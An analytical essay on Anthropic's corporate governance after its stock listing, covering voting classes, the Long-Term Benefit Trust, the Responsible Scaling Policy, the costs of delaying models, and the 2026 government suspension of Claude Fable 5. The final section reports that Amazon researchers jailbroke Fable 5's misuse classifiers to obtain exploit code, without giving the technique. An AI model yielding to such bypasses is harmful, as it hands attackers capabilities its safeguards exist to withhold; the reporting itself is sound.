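General votes are on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. There is only one Class F share. The founders decide how to use it by majority, with one vote each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore win a general vote against every other shareholder, including the other three founders.

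Amazon and Google very probably hold most of their stakes as Class N shares. Both are strategic partners, and both held non-voting shares when the Federal Trade Commission studied their partnerships with Anthropic. Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but if it sold them to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, which the buyer could vote. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Microsoft is also an investor in OpenAI. Any Class A shares the three companies received in the sale would carry votes.

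Investors who own about two-fifths of Anthropic seem to have no general vote. The company's market value of $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, at about $97 a share, implies some 13 billion shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's roughly 240 million shares at 3.2% of Class A, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares. Most of the rest are presumably Class N, the non-voting shares.

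### What 20% of Class A would buy

Suppose a pension fund owns 20% of the Class A shares, and the trust chooses four of the board's seven directors. According to Financial Express, all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of general votes, so the fund has 20% of that, or 9.98%. Amodei's voting share is halved in the same way, since his 3.2% of Class A gives him 1.6% of the total votes.

The fund has no vote on the trust's four directors. It can vote on the other three, but the founders decide each of those elections through their Class F share. The fund therefore could not put anyone on the board without the founders' support, even though its stake would have cost around $145 billion at the first day's closing price.

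The fund might be able to go to court, though. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power of "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year and keep that stake until the lawsuit ends.

The fund has 9.98% of all general votes, which would just miss a 10% threshold, but the agreement leaves the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own out of its count. If Class A makes up nearly all the remaining votes, the fund has about 20% and qualifies. An investor with half as many votes might also qualify, depending on how the agreement treats Class E.

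Few investors will meet the threshold alone, since 10% of Class A would cost more than $70 billion, but a group can combine its holdings. Nobody who first bought shares at the listing can sue before November 2027. The court would also be deciding whether someone had broken the trust agreement, so a lawsuit would be a poor way to stop a release planned for the next month. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share have their own rights to enforce the agreement. Suits over the company's public benefit have a separate, much lower threshold.

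### What the trust can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a stated aim instead of looking after property for particular people, as most trusts do. Anthropic created the trust's special shares when it closed its Series C funding round. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones.

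The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade or replace enough directors for the board to vote him out. To stop a single model, they would normally have to go through the directors in the same way.

Sharma reports that the proposed charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's board seats. On a board of seven, the trust might therefore choose three directors freely but need someone else's approval for the fourth, who would give it a majority.

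The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The exemption, which exists for companies with a controlling shareholder, lets a senior executive help choose candidates for the board that is supposed to supervise her.

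The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic has also announced that the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, which is a fair description of these two members. Bernanke ran a central bank through a financial crisis, so he is probably well qualified to choose directors and resist pressure from executives. He is less obviously qualified to judge whether a model's safeguards would stop someone from making a biological weapon, and would need expert help.

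### Overriding the trust

Shareholders have always been able to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed it called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post that quotes the lawyers, argued that the trust might have little power because Anthropic had not published how large a majority an override needed.

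*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post about the charter in force before the listing, gave some of the voting thresholds for overriding the trust. Shareholders could use either of two routes. One had several conditions, including the support of 75% of the voting preferred stock other than Series A. The other needed 85% of all voting stock except Class T. Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock, so Amazon and Google could not have used their non-voting shares for this.

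Changing the trust's powers in the charter also required the votes of 75% of the directors. On a board of seven that would mean six, so at least three of the four directors chosen by the trust would have to agree to weaken it. This protection may be weaker than it looks, because the post suggests that Anthropic's own account of the override may refer to the separate trust agreement, which could have different rules.

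Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them, without needing the support of outside investors. The employees would presumably take part through Class E, which gives them votes on a few matters.

This arrangement is better for safety than an override by investors in one respect, because the founders and the employees each need the other's agreement. The staff could save the trust by voting against the founders. But in November 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, and Anthropic's employees also have a great deal of money at stake. They might lose some of it if directors chosen by the trust held back a valuable model.

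Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A hostile investor could then replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Anthropic has also planned for the possible loss of the Class T shares; the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

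### Who approves a release

Anthropic makes decisions about catastrophic risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and centres on the Risk Report, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are, describes their safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
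2. Other staff look for gaps and weak reasoning, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff who is responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve any resulting plans to develop or release models.
4. They send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

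Under this normal procedure, the executives make the decision and must then inform the board and the trust, whose consent is not required.

Anthropic can release a new model without waiting for its next Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Between reports, the RSO's duties include approving relevant release decisions based on the company's risk assessments. According to Sharma, the prospectus also describes how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for abilities that could help cyberattackers before each release, after which the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. If a model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must also publish a separate analysis of it.

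Suppose Anthropic published a Risk Report on 1 March and released a much more capable model on 1 April. It would publish the separate analysis for the new model, but the next full report might not appear until 1 September. The trust would get regular briefings in the meantime, but customers could use the model for five months before the trustees saw a full report covering it.

### When the board and the trust must both agree

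The exception applies when an argument about "marginal risk" plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. For example, if a model could help criminals break into company networks, Anthropic might argue that releasing it would add little danger because a rival's model already gives them similar help.

This gives the trust a real veto at a sensible point. Any company in a race can argue that someone else will release a dangerous model anyway, and executives who want to launch have an incentive to believe it. Directors and trustees may be more sceptical, especially trustees who would gain nothing from the launch.

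However, the veto is easier to avoid than it appears. The policy does not define a "major role", and it makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls about its meaning. An executive who did not want a vote could present the comparison with competitors as background and base the decision on the model's safeguards. The policy also ties approval to the Risk Report, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would need approval for a model released between reports.

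The trust has ways to check what executives tell it. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must not have close personal ties to anyone there. Between them, the reviewers see every section of the report with very few redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Without a request from the trust, the policy requires a full outside review only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

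Staff are another source of information. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one director must receive it.

The RSO's power to block a release is less certain. The policy requires the chief executive and the RSO to make the final decision together, which suggests that either could refuse. But it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and does not protect the RSO from dismissal. An RSO who refused to approve an important release might need the board's help for the refusal to stand.

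### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of its models. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that has to show regulators its products are safe before it can sell them, but neither man is known as a specialist in AI safety.

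The committee has no role in the RSP's procedure for approving releases. It can presumably question management and advise the other directors, and the full board could order a delay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power, because it can halt a release itself.

Directors can also have a financial interest in Anthropic, while the trustees' arrangements are designed to keep trustees from having one. Financial Express mentions a proposed $3 million share purchase by Liddell. The stake would be a tiny part of a $1.3 trillion company, but it would mean a committee member could lose money from a delay he recommended.

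### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, as described in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy matched each level of ability with a set of safeguards, and Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

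Version 3.0 replaced this promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The main reason, given in the policy's current text, is that a pause by one developer while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

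Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Both promises apply only to a model that Anthropic judges highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is roughly doubling the normal pace of its own progress. Neither promise covers a less capable model that could help a small team make a biological weapon. Anthropic says it will keep or improve its existing protections against that danger, but it no longer promises to pause if they prove inadequate.

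The first promise will also be hard to trigger, because American rivals are, by Amodei's account, seldom far behind, and Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up. Mowshowitz sees the same reluctance to act alone in the prospectus. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will take the other steps in Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier" only if the rest of the industry joins in. If every developer makes its restraint depend on the others, none has to go first. The removal of the pledge fits Toner and McCauley's warning about self-regulation.

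Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, though. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a pause may achieve little, as Weiss's model of the guardian and the investor also implies. The old pledge was also voluntary, and Anthropic removed it before the pledge ever required it to stop. In April 2026, the company clarified that it might still pause in situations its promises do not cover, and it delayed training that November.

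Anthropic can therefore still pause, but it no longer has to. The change matters most to an RSO or director who wants to object. Under the old policy, they could point to a missing safeguard and a promise not to proceed without it. Now they have to persuade their colleagues that a delay is justified, even when a competitor may be about to launch.

The remaining promises also depend on a threshold that Anthropic has revised twice since February, in April and in July. Under the July revision, a model would not cross the threshold on the basis of faster AI progress if other factors slowed research as much as AI tools sped it up. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the threshold had been difficult to define. But each revision also moves the point at which the company has to consider a delay.

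### If management, the board and the trust disagree

Sharma asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among its management, board and trust, and whether that resolution would hold under the financial pressure of a delayed release. The RSP has no procedure for such a disagreement, but company law and the share structure settle more of the question than he suggests.

If Amodei wants to release a model and the board does not, the board can block the release, because directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. The RSP calls the executives' decision on a release "the ultimate determination", but it is a voluntary policy that the board approves, so it does not take away the board's powers. In practice, though, the directors may not hear about a release in time to stop it.

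A dispute between the board and the trust is harder to settle. The policy requires the trust's approval when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role, so the trust's refusal should stop the plan. In other cases the trustees can object, ask for an outside review or replace the directors they chose. The board could remove the trust's veto by rewriting the policy, because it only has to consult the trust about changes. The trustees could respond by replacing the directors they chose. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees together could then override the trust, which gives them final authority.

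A court probably would not enforce the policy during such a dispute. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and addresses legal requirements, such as California's law on frontier AI, in separate documents. A breach of the RSP would not necessarily break that law. The listing may add some pressure, since investors could sue if the prospectus had misled them about how Anthropic approves releases, but they would usually sue after losing money.

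Sharma is therefore right about the weeks before a launch, even if the dispute would eventually be settled. Replacing directors or overriding the trust takes time, and the RSP has no general rule that keeps a model off the market in the meantime. Sharma proposes that companies specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record their reasons before the release.

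Anthropic could go further and hold back any model while the RSO, the board or the trust had an unresolved written objection to it. The rule would need a time limit, or a single objector could block a model indefinitely. Thirty days would be a reasonable starting limit, since Anthropic already gives its outside reviewers that long.

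## What holding back a model costs Anthropic, and who bears it

Anthropic held models back twice in 2026, after dropping its pledge to pause. Dario Amodei publicly defended both decisions, so they are better evidence of what a delay costs than of whether anyone could force management to delay a release.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but called it too dangerous for the public, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The main worry was hacking. In June, Amodei cited the model as evidence of cyber risks to finance, infrastructure and national security.

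Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards and released the models generally. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If defenders get it first, they can fix some flaws before attackers start using it to look for them.

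Some of Anthropic's investors were probably among those partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft defend software and data centres that millions of customers rely on. An investor with early access could strengthen its own products while other companies waited, so it would have lost less from the restriction than an ordinary shareholder.

But early access does not include a say in the release. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally have made that decision. It is unclear whether the board or the trust took part.

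The restriction did not work perfectly. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That month the company also said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The lead was therefore short, and Anthropic went up to half of it without a general release. Four months probably overstates the delay, because Anthropic would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing.

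Amodei was replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice. He listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. One was to make its safeguards against biological misuse so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it. Unlike a delay, a strict safeguard can drive customers away for as long as the model is on sale.

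### What Anthropic delayed in November

Reports of the second case disagree about whether Anthropic delayed a model's training or its release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, linked the six-week delay to a public release. Nolan (2026) reported a delay in training, although the article's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release. Lotz (2026) referred to a training delay in the headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

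Amodei's own words settle it. He had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and announced it in a post that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces: "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first stage of training. The essay also describes two other measures, which Johnson quotes but runs together with the first. Anthropic had therefore done three separate things:

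- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were good enough.
- It limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

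The release pause costs Anthropic sales immediately. The pretraining delay won't reduce sales until the next model would have been ready, and the company may make up some of the lost time. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The limit on internal use slows the company's own work because Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems.

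Anthropic is also giving up its engineers' time. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, off the teams that build its models. If they stay in their new jobs, the next model may be delayed by more than the six weeks.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. The company had told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining by "more than a month", and it released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay was probably genuine, but anyone who had read the prospectus closely already knew about it, and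 most of the products Anthropic could sell that quarter were already on sale.

In his essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it does not.

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement, Nolan reports, and The Business Times' *Beyond our control* puts the gain at more than 10% later in the day, after a fall the week before. The gain doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, because other events may also have affected the price. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. There were also rumours that Anthropic had found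 a way to defeat encryption.

### A 90-day delay in numbers

Before the board approves a launch, Sharma wants the company's finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The calculation below illustrates such a test and is not a forecast.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up about 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz. Another 45% rise would bring it to $24.4 billion in the fourth quarter. If all of that growth came from new models, releasing them a quarter late would keep revenue at $16.8 billion and defer about $7.6 billion.

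Suppose also that Anthropic had planned for an adjusted operating margin of 11%, the same as in the third quarter, and could not cut any costs during the delay.

| Fourth quarter, $ billion | Launch on time | Launch 90 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.4 | 16.8 |
| Costs | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Adjusted operating result | 2.7 profit | 4.9 loss |

The assumption about growth favors a high estimate of what a delay costs. It has some support, because Anthropic told investors that new releases drive usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But customers also find more uses for models they already have. If new models accounted for half the growth, the delay would defer only $3.8 billion.

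However, the $7.6 billion covers only the first quarter. If Anthropic did not catch up after the launch, its revenue would stay three months behind. Revenue in the following quarter would be $24.4 billion instead of $35.3 billion, a gap of almost $11 billion. No company grows this fast for long, but the example shows why a fast-growing developer fears delay more than a mature one does.

Anthropic could easily survive the first quarter's loss. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had $131 billion in funds before its stock market listing brought in more. A $4.9 billion loss would use up less than 4% of that.

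Anthropic would still have to pay for computing during the delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. The bill would be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, or about $9.3 billion over ninety days. Anthropic also promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of about $2.8 billion a quarter. Together, the two contracts would cost roughly $12 billion during the delay, more than the deferred revenue.

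Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, gives $475 billion over a decade and says that Anthropic cannot cancel most of it. On either figure, the company needs years of rising revenue to pay. One late launch would not threaten its ability to do so, but a lasting loss of customers might. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, or some $3.4 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate. Losing both for a year would cost more than the 90-day delay.

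Anthropic could realistically lose customers if it holds back a model. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to rivals' better models, which suggests that customers switch when a competitor gets ahead.

During a delay, Anthropic could still get some value from the computing capacity reserved for the model, which it has to pay for anyway, by using it to test the model. Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing that the company used for AI research and development.

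### Who loses and who gains

The founders decide whether to accept these costs and also bear part of them. They could lose more from investors' reaction to a delay than from the missing sales. Amodei's 240 million shares were worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. If Anthropic's market value of about $1.3 trillion fell by exactly $7.6 billion, each share would lose less than 60 cents and he would lose about $140 million. If investors took the delay as a sign that growth was ending, and the shares fell by 10%, he would lose $2.3 billion.

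Employees lose the same amount per share, but many probably have most of their wealth in Anthropic and have little say over a launch. Someone who needs to sell shares to buy a house cannot wait a year for the price to recover. But an accident that destroyed the company would cost employees their jobs as well as their savings, so they have more to gain than most investors from avoiding one.

Public shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. Many own Anthropic through index funds, which also hold shares in its competitors. If a delay sends customers to Google or Microsoft, these investors lose on one holding and gain on another. They cannot offset a disaster this way. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic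 investors include blowback from runaway AI*. AI stocks had produced nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains that year, according to The New Republic, so such an incident could damage much of an index fund at once. A diversified shareholder should therefore be more willing than a founder to accept a delay, but has much less say in the decision.

The cloud partners may lose the least. They own shares, and they earn less if fewer people use Claude, but Anthropic must keep paying for most of the computing it has ordered. Some of them also sell competing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and claims the latest ranks first on an index of coding agents. SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing, is probably one of its largest customers, and sells its own Grok models. Either company could gain if Anthropic waited.

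The trustees are "financially disinterested", so they lose no money from a delay. They would benefit from an avoided disaster only in the way everyone else would. This makes it easier for them to support caution, although their decision would cost other people money.

By a rough calculation, a delay that cost shareholders $7.6 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing the entire $1.3 trillion by about 0.6 percentage points. A board that believed a model had a 1% chance of destroying the company, and that 90 days of work would remove most of that risk, should wait even if it cared only about shareholders.

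The public would want the delay at a much lower level of risk than shareholders would, because shareholders can lose no more than Anthropic is worth. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, calls the possibility that AI's capabilities will outpace its safety "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

Competition also makes waiting less attractive. Anthropic bears the whole cost of its own delay, but a disaster at OpenAI or Google could still wreck its business. If every developer had to delay, more of that risk would be removed, and Anthropic would lose less money because its customers would have no newer model to switch to. Amodei therefore has a good commercial reason to want the government to be able to impose delays, whatever his other reasons are.

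Anthropic's trial of a waiting period fits this reasoning. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones, though safety work may go ahead. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He is prepared to accept a much longer delay if his rivals must accept it too.

### Sharma's three tests

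Sharma argues that a company's promise to hold back a model is credible only if someone has the authority to pause, the company has the money to sustain the pause, and anyone who bypasses it faces consequences.

Anthropic clearly has the authority to pause when its chief executive wants to. The Mythos restriction and the November delay don't show what would happen if the Responsible Scaling Officer or a director wanted to stop a model that Amodei wanted to sell. Sharma also asks companies to state what must change before work restarts. Anthropic did name conditions in November, but they were general: better security, alignment and classifiers. If it had set a pass mark, such as the share of harmful requests the classifiers must block, outsiders could have judged whether it ended the pause too early.

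Anthropic is strongest financially. The 90-day delay in the example would reduce its funds only slightly, and Sharma's stress test is meant to measure that effect. He also wants boards to examine promises to customers, forecasts given to investors, and executives' pay. An executive whose bonus depended on this quarter's revenue might resist a delay that the company could easily afford. Anthropic's financial position could worsen as its computing bills grow, so the board should repeat the test before each major launch.

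Anthropic looks weak on the third test. Sharma wants any bypass reported promptly to the board committee in charge, followed by a plan to correct it and clear consequences for whoever was responsible. Anthropic's employees can report a breach of its scaling policy anonymously, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive, but neither is a penalty fixed in advance. A director who discovered a breach after a successful launch would have to argue for punishing the people who had just made the company a lot of money.

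Customers could apply some of the missing pressure. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate the right to be told when promised protections change materially, to have problems fixed and, where feasible, to leave the contract. The two customers that account for a fifth of Anthropic's revenue are presumably well placed to demand such terms. But if they are SpaceX and Microsoft, they may care more about getting the next model early than about how Anthropic tested it.

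Penalties also require someone to notice a breach, such as an Anthropic team using a new model for forbidden research during the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say who checks compliance or records which projects used the model, and that Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety work. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company who could do some of this checking. But Mowshowitz reports that developers have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

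## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: an investor's concerns and government action

Anthropic's management chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to delay training in November. Between those two decisions, the US government forced the company to withdraw two models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials acted after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told them its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

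### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, refused most requests that could help a cyberattacker. Mythos 5 refused fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times that Fable 5 was coming, and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

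On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials and shared its researchers' report. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

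The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

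Unlike a veto over releases, the order therefore restricted use inside the company as well as sales to customers.

### What Amazon told officials

The Decoder, citing The Information and Axios, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns directly to senior administration officials. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* includes a similar account from a person familiar with the matter and describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who did so. The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that he told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about cyberattacks.

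Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask a leading cloud provider for advice on security risks, and that the company does not share details of those discussions. Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that Politico's source also said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Jassy was answering officials' questions rather than lobbying them to act. It is unclear whether Amazon had shown its findings to Anthropic first.

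Axios, relying on unnamed sources, attributes the shutdown to the calls from Amazon and the other companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states only that the order "came after" the government became aware of Amazon's report. None of these accounts describes Amazon asking the government to take the model off the market.

Officials say they acted because of how Anthropic responded to the flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a "trusted partner" of both sides had found it, and that Dario Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most* (Gold, 2026) identified that partner as Amazon. Semafor's sources said the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same technique, though Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised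 Chinese access with the company.

Both sides agree that Amodei argued the flaw was minor, but they disagree about whether the government gave him enough information to judge the danger for himself. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence by the time of the order.

### A real flaw, but probably a small one

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's misuse classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a margin for error. A user with a minor "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing safeguards, may therefore get answers only to those probably harmless requests. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be far more serious. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

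Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask. Amazon had found a real flaw, because the model did something its classifiers were meant to block, but the public evidence suggests the flaw gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

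### An export licence for a chatbot

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Amodei that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy.

His order took the form of a licence requirement. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department can privately notify a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something, in what officials call an "is informed" letter. Under these rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can also count as an export. Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them.

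The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

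The regulation fits the order poorly because it concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, while the order also covered British and Canadian engineers at Anthropic. The Act seems to fit better, but it is doubtful whether a company exports anything when a customer abroad sends a question to a model on an American server. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

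Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". On 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to explain its actions. Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that the government had still given no official explanation.

### How the suspension ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order. On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Tech Policy Press observed that this did little to answer the deeper questions about using export controls this way.

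Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing for the tests. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter recorded an agreement to work on "protocols and standards" for future models. These commitments, which came out of a dispute about one flaw, gave the government a larger role in Anthropic's later releases.

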